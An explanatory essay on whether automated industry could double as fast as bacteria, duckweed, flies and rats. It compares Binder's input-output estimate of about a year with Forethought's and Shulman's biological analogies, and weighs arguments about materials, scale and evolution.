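# Why machines may not copy themselves as fast as living things do

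## How fast organisms and factories copy themselves

A replicator is any system, living or artificial, that makes copies of itself from inputs. Bacteria, duckweed and rats all qualify. No robot does yet, because robots are made in factories that need human workers and buy their steel, chips and electricity from outside. A self-expanding industry might qualify as a whole. It would be a collection of mines, factories, power plants and robots large enough to produce everything needed to build more of itself.

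A well-fed bacterium doubles in minutes. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy using American production methods would double in roughly a year. The detailed calculation is in the first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Forecasters of advanced AI's effects disagree about whether the bacterium's speed is any guide to how far the economy's doubling time could shrink.

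Doubling time is the time a growing stock takes to become twice as large, whether the stock consists of cells, animals, robots or factories. The growth rate, written λ, is the proportional increase per unit of time under continuous exponential growth, where each new member of the stock starts contributing as soon as it exists. One follows from the other:

doubling time = 0.693 / λ

Because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, a stock of robots growing at λ = 0.693 a year doubles every year. A stock of 1,000 grows to 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and just over a million after ten. If the same robots doubled every week, they would pass a million in ten weeks.

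Payback time is how long a piece of equipment takes to produce as much as was consumed in making it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. Payback time limits growth. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, and everything else were free, their number could grow by at most a tenth per day (λ = 0.1 a day), doubling every 6.9 days at the fastest. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than the panels do.

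Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a replicator can supply for itself. A robot that assembles other robots from bought-in parts has low closure, and its assembly speed is a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply, because the suppliers have to keep up too. A national economy with no foreign trade has full closure by definition, and Binder's calculation treats the United States as such an economy.

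### Measured doubling times

Microbiologists usually calculate a doubling time from a growth curve. For example, in *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins*, an instrument recorded the cloudiness of each culture every five minutes. The researchers fitted an exponential to the early part of the record, then divided the natural logarithm of 2 by its rate to get the doubling time. This figure applies to the culture at the temperature and on the food used in the experiment.

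How fast bacteria multiply depends a good deal on the conditions. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from salt-marsh mud, is among the fastest growers known. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) lists growth rates for it as high as 4.43 per hour, or one doubling every 9.4 minutes. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, researchers have seen such rates mainly on nutrient-rich media and for short stretches of a culture's life. The textbook doubling time for *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium and the standard laboratory organism, is 20 minutes. In *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) found that a strain from food doubled in 17 to 18 minutes in rich broth and in 51 to 54 minutes in a plainer, chemically defined medium.

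*E. coli* divides far more slowly in the wild than in the laboratory. Nobody can watch it divide in the gut, so *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates its doubling time from mutations. Wild *E. coli* accumulates about 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per site of its genome each year, and laboratory *E. coli* about 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site each generation. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. The standard error is half the estimate, and the method assumes that the mutation rate per generation is the same in both places, but even a large error would leave the wild doubling time much longer than the laboratory's 20 minutes. An industry also depends on the resources around it, so the laboratory figure may not be the fair one to compare it with.

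Cyanobacteria are a closer match for a solar-powered industry, because they live by photosynthesis and build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. The shortest doubling time in *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* is 1.9 hours, under continuous strong light. The fastest-growing plant known is *Wolffia*, a rootless duckweed the size of a pinhead. According to the Salk Institute's *Research catches up to world's fastest-growing plant* (2021), its daughter plants bud off the mother, and the genus has lost many of the genes that other plants use for roots and defence. The shortest doubling time in *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species* is a little over a day, but the four duckweed species in *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions* took from about four days to four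 weeks to double.

Forecasters mostly take their figures for animals from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply. Its fruit-fly figure is calculated from egg counts and its rat figure comes from a school textbook, so both are less reliable than the microbial measurements.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
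| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.4 to 25.1 minutes | Salted medium, 30 to 37 °C; fastest on rich medium | Brückner and colleagues |
| *E. coli*, laboratory | 17 to 18 minutes | Rich broth, 37 °C | Irwin and colleagues |
| *E. coli*, wild | About 15 hours | Inferred from mutation counts | Gibson and colleagues |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 1.9 hours | 41 °C, continuous strong light, 3% carbon dioxide | *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* |
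| *Wolffia microscopica* (duckweed) | 29.3 hours | Controlled environment | *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species* |
| Fruit fly | About 1 day | Calculated for 29 °C, with no deaths | Forethought |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | Good conditions | Forethought |
| Automated US industry, free labour | 1.1 years | 2017 methods, plants as busy as now, all output reinvested | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
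| The same, with robot costs, dearer mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.2 years | Plants staffed around the clock, all output reinvested | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |

The gap depends heavily on the organism. Industry copies itself about 60,000 times slower than the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* does at its fastest, but only about ten times slower than rats do.

### Copying one unit and doubling the whole

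Doubling time is easy to confuse with the time it takes to make a single copy or the time a newborn takes to start reproducing. All three are the same for a bacterium that splits in half, but they differ in animals. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* covers house flies from five dairies in Riyadh. In the fastest-growing population, one generation took 24 days, but the population doubled every 3.7 days because each fly left 89 offspring on average. An 89-fold increase in 24 days amounts to about six and a half doublings.

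Industry shows the opposite pattern, because single machines and factories can be produced quickly but industry as a whole doubles slowly. Binder supposes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night. It would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Neither number is a doubling time for industry. Robots need motors, motors need copper, and copper needs mines, smelters and power. This whole chain has to double before there are twice as many robots and twice the means of making them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up just 1.4% of output, so a short payback time for robots is little evidence of how fast the other 98.6% can grow.

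### From an input-output table to a growth rate

Binder covers the whole chain using input-output tables, which are national accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau still surveys businesses every five years to help compile them. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

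A made-up economy with two products shows how a growth rate comes out of such a table. In a year, a machine can either make one new machine, using up a tonne of steel, or make four tonnes of steel. The owner of 100 machines gets the fastest growth by putting 20 of them on steel and 80 on machines, because the 20 make 80 tonnes a year, exactly what the 80 need to make 80 new machines. With 90 making machines, the other ten make only 40 tonnes of steel, so most of the 90 stand idle. With 70 making machines, some of the steel goes unused. If ten machines in every hundred wear out each year, the best split leaves a net gain of 70 per hundred, which gives λ = 0.7 a year and a doubling time of almost exactly one year. The stock can't grow any faster, because nobody consumes anything and all of its output already goes into reproducing it.

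The real calculation does this for 398 sectors at once. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest rate at which such a system can expand. In matrix form the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x lists the yearly output of every sector. Ax is the part that other production uses up along the way (the steel in the toy example), and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. Bx is the entire stock of machines and buildings behind that output, so λBx is what the economy must add to the stock each year to grow at rate λ. Only one mix of sectors lets all of them grow in step at the maximum rate. That mix looks nothing like the United States of today. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

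With free labour and plants as busy as they are now, λ is 0.61 a year, which gives the doubling time of 1.1 years in the table. Running every plant around the clock, as in wartime but with normal stops for maintenance, raises λ to 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, λ would be 1.38, a doubling every six months. Starting from the wartime figure, Binder finds that paying for the robots and computers that replace workers lowers λ to 0.79, and that poorer ores and costlier energy lower it further to 0.70. Average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings then lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years, because a half-finished factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing. All these figures assume that people consume nothing. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

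The result seems fairly reliable as an order of magnitude. The tables describe processes that already run at scale, and tables for other advanced economies give similar rates. Forethought gets about the same result with a cruder method. American manufacturing has capital worth roughly twice the value it adds in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and round-the-clock work and better management by AI might bring that to one year or less. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the method to Forethought. The result depends most on the assumption of full automation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, doubling takes 2.1 years at current plant use.

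The one-year estimate has two limits that affect any comparison with organisms. First, it describes the steady pace of an economy that has already shifted into heavy industry. Binder expects that shift to take several years, with electricity generation needing about four years for its first doubling. Second, the estimate assumes 2017 technology, so better machines might be faster.

### Why forecasters care about the gap

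Sceptics attribute the gap to four differences between living things and machines. Living things consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, while machines also need metals such as copper, nickel and tin, which miners must extract from large amounts of rock. Cells grow at mild temperatures, whereas steel and silicon are made in furnaces. Many machine parts work only if their dimensions are almost exactly right, while soft tissue can vary more. A bacterium does all its manufacturing inside one membrane, but industry divides the work among mines, smelters, chip plants and assembly halls that must all expand together.

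If those differences are permanent, organisms are a poor guide to the future of robots, and industry's shortest possible doubling time may be close to a year or a modest fraction of one. If engineering can remove them, much shorter times may be possible. The world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks robots could start out doubling about once a year, and it puts the eventual limit at days or weeks, based on how fast flies and rats reproduce.

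A technological lead gives a larger advantage when production doubles faster. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years ahead of its rival has four times the rival's production, as Binder points out. If it doubles every week, a lead of eight weeks gives a 256-fold advantage, and the rival would have had less time to respond than Tesla took to build one factory.

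## The case that organisms show what machines could do

Organisms are physical systems that use matter and energy to make more organisms, in many species within hours or days. No law of physics can forbid that speed, since living things reach it. If a fully automated economy would need about a year to double, as Binder calculates, the delay must come from the way people currently make machines, and better engineering might remove it.

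The argument is most persuasive for organisms that need little help from outside. Bacteria in broth are weaker evidence, because their speed could depend on sugars and amino acids that other organisms made. Cyanobacteria are stronger evidence, because they feed themselves by photosynthesis. They have to build their own light collectors as well as their copying machinery, and the fastest still double in about two hours. So gathering thinly spread solar energy, making thousands of kinds of molecule and copying a long set of instructions need not take months.

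In the comments under Forethought's post on the web forum LessWrong, one reader noted that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, and called this a hard limit on any factory that runs on them. Another replied that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days, so the limit applies to today's panels and not to solar power in general. That reply seems right, though it doesn't explain how anyone would build a better panel.

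*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, takes the argument much further. It describes tiny general-purpose factories that would build almost any machine on instruction, and offers algae as evidence that such things already exist. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered and able to copy themselves, but it is much harder to establish whether that makes a factory for almost any machine possible.

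### From flies and rats to robots

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar begin by saying that for a self-copying machine's growth to be useful to people, it would need to build machines that could eventually lead, through any number of steps, to every machine in a modern economy. They imagine two ways this could work. The replicators could have something like an instinct that, under certain conditions, switches them from multiplying to building more complicated machines, or they could take instructions from AI systems.

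Multiplying first and building useful equipment afterwards would save a lot of time, because the slow work would be done once, at the end, instead of in every doubling. Replicators that double every six weeks grow a thousandfold in 60 weeks. Even if turning them into useful equipment then took a year, the whole process would take a little over two years, while an industry that doubles annually needs ten years to grow as much.

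Bacteria are probably too simple for either arrangement, so Davidson and Hadshar look instead for the fastest breeders among animals with brains, which can at least adjust their behaviour to what they sense. Their first choice is the fruit fly. At 29 °C, a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day from the day she matures. One male and one female can therefore become 202 adults in eight days, because the eggs from the first two days of laying have matured by then.

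A 101-fold increase is 6.7 doublings, which makes 1.2 days for each. Forethought rounds this to one day, and the rounding turns out to be fair. If F(t) is the number of adult females on day t, and half of the 100 eggs are female, then

F(t) = F(t − 1) + 50 × F(t − 7)

If this continues for long enough, growth settles at 94% a day, or a doubling every 25 hours. The assumptions are generous, since 100 eggs a day is a maximum and no fly dies, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If only a quarter of the eggs survived to breed, the population would still double every 1.4 days. Slower maturing matters more, and flies that took 14 days to grow up would double every 1.9 days. The house flies from Riyadh dairies, with measured survival and egg counts, took 3.7 days, so it is reasonable to say that flies can double their numbers in days.

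Flies are weak, however, and nobody can program them. A computer chip runs any program written in its language, but there is no "fruit-fly-readable code", as Forethought puts it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore add the rat as a more cautious example. Its six-week doubling time amounts to almost nine doublings a year, or about 400-fold growth. Rats are stronger and cleverer than flies, but nobody can program them either. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from the two animals that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

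They check this against a second estimate based on experience curves, which describe how a product's cost tends to fall by a fixed proportion each time production doubles. They expect robots to multiply faster as they get cheaper to make. From data on other industries, they estimate that cutting the doubling time tenfold would take between one and five tenfold increases in production. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots, each using 100 watts, as a human body does. Reaching that number from 100,000 would take nine tenfold increases. If the doubling time starts at one year, it would fall to a few days at the slowest learning rate, a few hours at the middle one and less than a second at the fastest.

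No robot could copy itself in less than a second, so the calculation evidently runs past the point where learning would stop. It also gives much shorter doubling times because it starts with a product that hardly exists yet. Power stations already exist in large numbers, and Forethought sees room for world energy use to grow by only 1,000 to 10,000 times. With growth of 1,000 times, the slowest learning rate gives a doubling time of three months and the middle one about five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they left out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which could limit growth in everything else. When these are considered, the check supports doubling times of weeks or months better than days.

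### Shulman's use of the same comparison

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced many AI forecasters, had drawn on biology in a similar way two years earlier. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he used engineering and prices to estimate how fast an industry run by advanced AI could copy itself. He compared a robot's cost with the work it could do, allowed for the extra expense of building factories in a hurry, and arrived at a doubling time of months. He then added that months need not be the limit for technology, because living things reproduce faster.

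Shulman notes that some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes, but only with abundant food and in ideal conditions, which an industry would have to build equipment to provide. Cyanobacteria can double in a day on sunlight alone, but it is hard to keep their conditions ideal and to get a product out of the water, which he thinks is why they don't already feed everyone. He is interested in fruit flies because each one has a brain, so a growing population mass-produces computing hardware. But he told Patel that brains grow with partly random connections and have no port for loading data. A factory-made chip can run a trained AI as soon as someone copies the file onto it.

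Shulman returned to the subject in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by Rob Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) In sunny places, the best thin-film solar panels take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and the price of solar panels has fallen from around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1. Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement or so could let energy production double in about a month. He cites organisms as a reason to believe that this improvement is physically possible.

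If fruit flies turned out to be irrelevant to robots, Shulman's estimate of months would still have engineering to support it, but Forethought's estimate of days would lose most of its support. Shulman also told Patel that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy that Earth could shed as heat. Ten doublings would close that gap. They would take less than two weeks at fruit-fly speed and ten months at one doubling a month, so even at Shulman's slower rate, industry would reach the planet's heat limit within a year.

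### Floor or ceiling?

Forethought calls days or weeks "an upper bound" on how fast robots could multiply, meaning that robots could never double faster than that. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was backwards, arguing that there is no more reason to think evolution found the shortest possible doubling time than to think the cheetah sets a speed limit for robots. Since some organisms already double in days, the commenter argued, a superintelligent AI should be able to do at least as well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin also treated organisms as a "lower bound" on speed, although he wondered whether a lily pad was a good analogy for an economy of silicon and metal.

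The two readings are separate claims, and both could be false. One is that no machine will ever double faster than the fastest suitable animal. The other is that some useful machine will be able to double at least that fast.

Davidson gave up the first claim, agreeing that he had been wrong to call the figure an upper bound, because engineers might design something that both doubles faster than flies and can rebuild an economy. He did not accept the second claim, because flies may lack the strength and intelligence to rebuild an economy, so machines that can may have to be slower. He now regards the biological figure as an estimate of the maximum speed that could be too high or too low. He also pointed out that people today reinvest only about a fifth of what the economy produces. If that continued, robots would double about five times more slowly than he and Hadshar had calculated.

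This position is sensible, but it gives the figure much less weight than the note does, because an estimate that might be too fast or too slow by an unknown amount does not set a limit. Davidson has not abandoned the fast figures, though. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and his colleague Will MacAskill were still discussing the case for weekly doubling times.

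Cars outrun cheetahs, but the comparison is less helpful than it looks because cars need roads, refineries and repair shops, while a cheetah feeds itself, heals and has cubs. Engineers have often beaten animals at a single task by dropping everything else the animal does. They can drop little from a self-copying machine, because it must also copy the parts that do the copying. No machine has yet reproduced itself from raw materials, so there is no record of engineers overtaking biology at this task.

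### What natural selection favours

However, the commenter was right about evolution. Natural selection spreads whichever traits leave the most surviving descendants in the conditions a species meets. Multiplying quickly when food is unlimited is only one way to do that, and often a minor one. Most wild populations stay about the same size over long periods, so the average individual only replaces itself. An animal that survives hunger, disease and rivals may then leave more descendants than one that matures a little sooner. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, but in the wild it seems to take about 15 hours.

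Larger and more complex organisms also tend to double more slowly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin compared cyanobacteria, insects, mice and humans, whose numbers grow by perhaps 4% a year at best. He suggested that a complicated economy might also take years to double. Shulman agreed about the trend but attributed much of it to food. A wild chicken has to search for its food and gets only slightly more energy from it than it uses in the search, so it would not benefit from growing at full speed. Breeders who could supply unlimited feed have produced chickens that are far bigger at six weeks old than a wild adult.

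The chickens show that an animal's body can grow much faster than it does in nature. They are weaker evidence about doubling times, because the six-week figure is for one bird's weight gain. A flock doubles only after hens have matured, laid eggs and hatched them.

Learning also slows people down. A child needs years of practice before it can do an adult's work, and a large brain uses calories that could have gone into having more children. Shulman argues that AI would avoid this delay, because developers train a system once and then copy it into every new machine. This is the clearest advantage robots have over organisms.

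Evolution is also limited in the designs it can reach. Forethought describes it as a blind search that is unlikely to have reached the physical limits of what bodies can do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of the open ocean, most of which is nearly empty of life because nutrients sink out of the sunlight and no plant or animal can build a pump to bring them back up. Plants and algae store energy at about 10¹⁴ watts, out of roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Solar panels already convert a larger share of the light that falls on them than leaves do.

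So there is good reason to think that most organisms double more slowly than their materials would allow. The reason is weaker for the organisms forecasters choose, because they choose the fastest ones. Fruit flies breed in rotting fruit that may be gone within weeks, and bacteria compete for food that arrives in short bursts. Natural selection has probably pushed both hard towards speed, which leaves less for an engineer to improve. None of this is evidence about how long it takes to build a furnace, because evolution has never produced one.

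### Possible for which kind of matter?

Organisms prove that some arrangements of matter can copy themselves in days. The forecast also assumes that something that copies itself this fast could do a machine's work. That follows only if the work does not require slow-growing parts.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder accepts that biology proves much faster self-copying is possible. But cyanobacteria and microalgae cannot generate electricity, form large and stable structures or carry energy over long distances, so he concludes that nothing like algae could power an economy, however quickly it doubled.

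Animals do better on some of these counts. A rat has a stable body, muscles, senses and a brain that acts as a small computer, and a rat population doubles all of these in six weeks. This is evidence that complicated moving bodies can double in less than a year, and it is more relevant to robots than anything a bacterium does. But a rat's body makes only more rats. It does not roll steel or print circuits, and the six weeks do not include the time needed to build equipment that could.

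Humans are the only organism to have built an industrial economy, and they breed slowly. Even at 4% growth a year, the human population would take about 18 years to double, compared with a year or so for automated industry. Much of that delay comes from the years people spend learning, which copying trained AI would remove. But people also built mines, furnaces and power stations outside their bodies, and those would have to double as well.

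A supporter of the biological comparison can answer that future machines need not resemble today's. The human body is a capable robot made mostly of common elements, and engineered organisms might one day grow equipment that factories now assemble. The doubling times of flies and rats would be a fair guide if living or lifelike material could take over most of industry's work. But if it could replace only the workers, it would speed up a small part of the economy, and even a fast-growing workforce would have to wait for steelworks to be built.

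## The case that biological speed does not carry over to machines

Duckweed can double without a steelworks. For people who reject the biological comparison, that is why it fails: organisms multiply quickly because they never have to make the things that take industry so long. Their argument draws on biologists, physicists and engineers who compared living and artificial technology in general, mostly without asking how fast either could double. It runs as follows:

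1. Organisms build themselves mainly from a few common elements, in water and at mild temperatures.
2. Machines that can run an industrial economy need some materials and shapes that no process of that kind can make, such as steel beams, copper cable and silicon chips.
3. Making those materials and shapes takes more energy, more equipment or more time than growing the same weight of tissue.
4. The energy, equipment and time that go into each copy determine how fast the copies can multiply.

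Therefore, an organism's doubling time is poor evidence of how fast machines could double.

To argue that hard materials would make machines copy themselves slowly, a sceptic has to show both that these materials take much longer to make than soft ones and that useful machines need a lot of them. Suppose a 100-kilogram machine can make 10 kilograms of soft material a day. If it consists entirely of soft material, a copy takes ten days and the machines double every 6.9 days at the fastest. Now suppose that metal takes 50 times as long to make per kilogram. With one kilogram of metal in each machine, a copy takes 14.9 days and the doubling time rises to 10.3 days. With 50 kilograms of metal, a copy takes 255 days and the doubling time is almost six months.

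### Slower now, slower for ever, or not comparable

People who accept these premises can draw different conclusions from them. The mildest, which nobody in the debate denies, is that machines currently copy themselves more slowly than organisms. Forethought and Shulman both start from a robot industry that doubles in months or a year, and cite flies and bacteria to argue that it could double faster.

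The conclusion that machines will always be slower is much bolder. It requires the claims about materials and their cost to hold for every technology anyone could develop, including ones that look nothing like the industry of 2017. A single workable design for a useful machine that doubles in days would refute that conclusion.

It is also possible that how fast living things copy themselves is not evidence about how fast machines can. If flies multiply quickly because of features that useful machines cannot share, their speed is no reason to expect robots to double in days, or to rule it out. Robots might even be faster. Forecasters would then have to work from engineering instead of biology, as Shulman did for his estimate of months.

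The numbered argument leads to this last conclusion. It is easier to defend than the claim that machines will always copy themselves slowly, but less reassuring to anyone who hopes for slow copying.

### What organisms build with, and what they do without

In *Biomimicry* (1997), the science writer Janine Benyus contrasted living things, which make their materials under conditions that life can tolerate, with the "heat, beat and treat" approach of industry. *Organic Production Systems* (Demeester, Eichler and Loch, 2004) took up this contrast in a detailed comparison of a cell with a factory. It describes a cell that converts its food into about 30 intermediate compounds. From these the cell makes four nucleotides, 20 amino acids and some sugars and fatty acids, which make up its DNA, proteins, carbohydrates and fats.

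A cell's machines are its enzymes, the proteins that carry out its chemical reactions, and they are made of the same amino acids as its other proteins. When a cell no longer needs an enzyme, it can take it apart and build a different one from the pieces, whereas a factory cannot turn an idle lathe into a pump. Demeester and colleagues don't regard this difference as permanent. They present the cell as a possible model for future manufacturing, though they admit it is too early to know whether a few common building blocks could meet all of industry's needs.

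Steven Vogel, a biologist at Duke University, studied how living things differ from the things people build. His book *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998) treats living things as a second technology that people can compare with their own. His essay *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003) lists useful things that organisms lack. As far as anyone knows, no organism contains metal as a solid material, even though every cell has enzymes that handle metal atoms. Animals such as certain marine worms come closest, stiffening their jaws with compounds of zinc or copper. No organism has a wheel and axle large enough to see, and none has an engine that runs on heat. Heat engines can be more efficient than muscle and deliver more power for their weight.

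Vogel also compared stiffness with toughness, which is the work it takes to break a material. Living materials seem to gain one only by losing some of the other, while many metals and other manufactured materials have much more of both. Even spider silk, despite its reputation for being stronger than steel, is only about as strong as the steel in Vogel's comparison. It has a twentieth of that steel's stiffness, so a floor hung from it would sag.

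This is good evidence that people use materials organisms do not make, but weaker evidence that machines could not do without them. Vogel's *Better Bent Than Broken*, an article about flexible structures in nature, gives several reasons why people prefer stiff ones. Some are physical, because only metals and ceramics survive the heat of ovens and engines, and a cutting tool has to be hard. Others have more to do with people, who like floors that don't sag underfoot and have long experience with wood, stone and metal. An industry without human workers could presumably ignore some of these.

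The same article indirectly addresses copying speed. A structure needs more material to resist bending than to resist breaking. Vogel suggests that organisms economise on structure because whatever they save can go into reproduction. If he is right, flexible bodies are part of the reason organisms multiply so fast, and a robot with a rigid frame is at a disadvantage because it needs extra material that a worm does not.

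Vogel thought that biological and human technology differ even more in how they make things than in what they make. According to a review of his book in American Scientist (1998), he was struck that cells are factories smaller than their products. The cells that build a tree are tiny compared with it, whereas a car plant is much larger than a car. An organism therefore copies its factories as it grows, but industry has to build them separately.

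The reviewer disagreed with Vogel about why animals have no metal parts. Vogel seemed convinced that animals would be better off with them, and one explanation he considered was that seawater contains little iron or aluminium. The reviewer replied that iron dissolved readily in the oceans three billion years ago, when there was little free oxygen. Metal is useful to people partly because they can hammer a bent piece straight. An animal cannot do that to a tooth, and it may do better to grow a new one. If organisms lack metal because it would not help them, its absence is not evidence that growing metal parts would be slow or impossible.

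### How often engineers and organisms use the same solution

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, tried to measure the difference. They used TRIZ, a Russian system for solving engineering problems, which the inventor Genrich Altshuller and his helpers based on some three million patents. Its main idea is that an inventor usually faces a conflict between properties, as when a thicker wall is stronger but also heavier. TRIZ has a grid that pairs 39 such properties with one another and lists which of 40 "inventive principles" might resolve each conflict.

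Vincent's team simplified the system to six things a solution can change: substance, structure, energy, space, time and information. They then looked at how organisms resolve the same kinds of conflict. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* (2026), they covered 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions. The principles behind the biological and technical solutions matched only 12% of the time.

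The Bath biologist Julian Vincent explains the results in *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?* Insects and their relatives measure the forces on their outer shell through small holes that change shape under load. Engineers avoid holes in heavily loaded places because cracks can start there, so they usually attach a separate gauge. Organisms and engineers differed most in their use of energy. For systems between a micrometre and a centimetre in size, engineers solved 70% of problems by changing something about energy, while organisms did so at most 5% of the time. Organisms relied more on information, beginning with DNA, which specifies proteins that assemble themselves into larger structures.

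The 70% comes from counting kinds of solution and does not measure how much energy engineers use. Heating a chemical reaction to speed it up counts as a change in energy, but so does letting a part vibrate at its natural frequency so that it needs less power. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* (2021), which gives the figure as 60%, takes it to refer to a vast amount of energy, but Vincent says explicitly that it does not. The study supports the claim that organisms and engineers work differently. It did not measure joules or hours, so it does not support the claim that machines take more energy or time to make.

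Even the 12% depends on which examples the researchers chose and how they sorted them. Vincent attributes much of the difference to engineers' habits. Engineers use more than 350 kinds of polymer, while organisms use proteins and polysaccharides (long chains of sugars). He thinks six common plastics could do most of what engineers need.

### Soft machines and hard ones

The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, traces the difference to size. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he describes the molecular machines inside cells as soft and flexible. They work by changing shape and rely on Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them, to bring parts together. The parts then stick to one another in the right arrangement, a process called self-assembly. Engineers' machines, by contrast, have rigid parts that fit closely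 and turn or slide past each other.

Biological and mechanical designs each suit their own scale. Jones considers a submarine small enough to travel through a blood vessel. Viscosity would affect the submarine's motion far more than inertia would. Brownian motion would shake its hull and bend its gears, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Jones was arguing against molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build products with machines that position individual molecules. The reverse problem matters more for the speed of ordinary machines, because Brownian motion can bring two proteins together but cannot lift a piston into an engine. In *On being the right size, revisited*, Nicholson makes a similar point about biologists who describe cells as machines, arguing that Brownian motion dominates at the scale of cells and molecules, while gravity and inertia dominate at the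 scale of large objects.

This seems a solid reason to doubt that the cell's methods would work on a factory floor. Those methods can still produce large things, such as trees and whales, because billions of cells do the assembly at a small scale. Fratzl and Weinkamer (2007) note that growth gives a branch or a bone its outer form and internal structure together. An engineer usually obtains a material first and shapes it afterwards. Jones's physics rules out only the shortcut of assembling large, rigid parts by shaking them.

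Jones does not conclude that artificial machines must be slow. He accepts that rigid nanomachines break no physical law, but thinks they are the least promising route. According to the summary of his later writing in the Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, he expects advanced nanotechnology to use soft machines that work like biological ones. Such machines would be more like organisms, which would make the biological comparison more relevant.

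### A robot's hand and a pond of algae

The argument also appears in the debate about AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants if every human died. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

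One of Lee's reasons is that the human hand may always be better at some tasks, because it rests on "a different kind of technology stack than steel and plastic". A cut finger heals, and Lee knows of no conventional way to manufacture anything that repairs itself like that. He compares this with flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

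These remarks are about what bodies can do and how long they last, which affects doubling times only indirectly. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Binder's hypothetical robot needs six weeks of work to pay for itself. If it broke beyond repair after one week, it would earn back only a sixth of its cost, and a population of such robots could not grow. Cheap repairs would remove most of the problem, so the example shows that durability matters, but not that machines made of steel and plastic can't be durable.

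Lee is tentative about all this. He isn't sure about the hand, and he puts the chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient at only 10 or 20%. Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots and develop a more efficient technology inspired by biology. Lee grants that clever enough AI would probably find something, but he thinks it might take decades. This disagreement is about how long a new technology would take to invent, not how fast it would double once it existed.

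Binder's objection to algae is that they can neither supply electricity nor hold up a large structure. This depends far more on what the copies can do than on what they are made of, since algae containing copper still couldn't serve as a power grid.

Other organisms have some of the abilities that algae lack. Trees hold up heavy structures for centuries and electric eels generate current, but neither doubles in hours. No known organism combines the speed of algae with the abilities that industry needs, so nobody can tell from biology how much those abilities would slow down copying. This supports treating the two speeds as not comparable, but it doesn't show that machines will always copy themselves slowly. Binder doesn't believe they will, and calculates that a redesigned solar power system could double in weeks.

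### Which premises depend on physics?

Physics partly determines how organisms build themselves. Most proteins lose their shape well below the temperature of a kitchen oven, so anything that builds with them has to stay cool. The elements organisms use depend more on evolutionary history. Vogel points out that natural selection can use only what is available locally and rarely replaces a design once many other parts depend on it.

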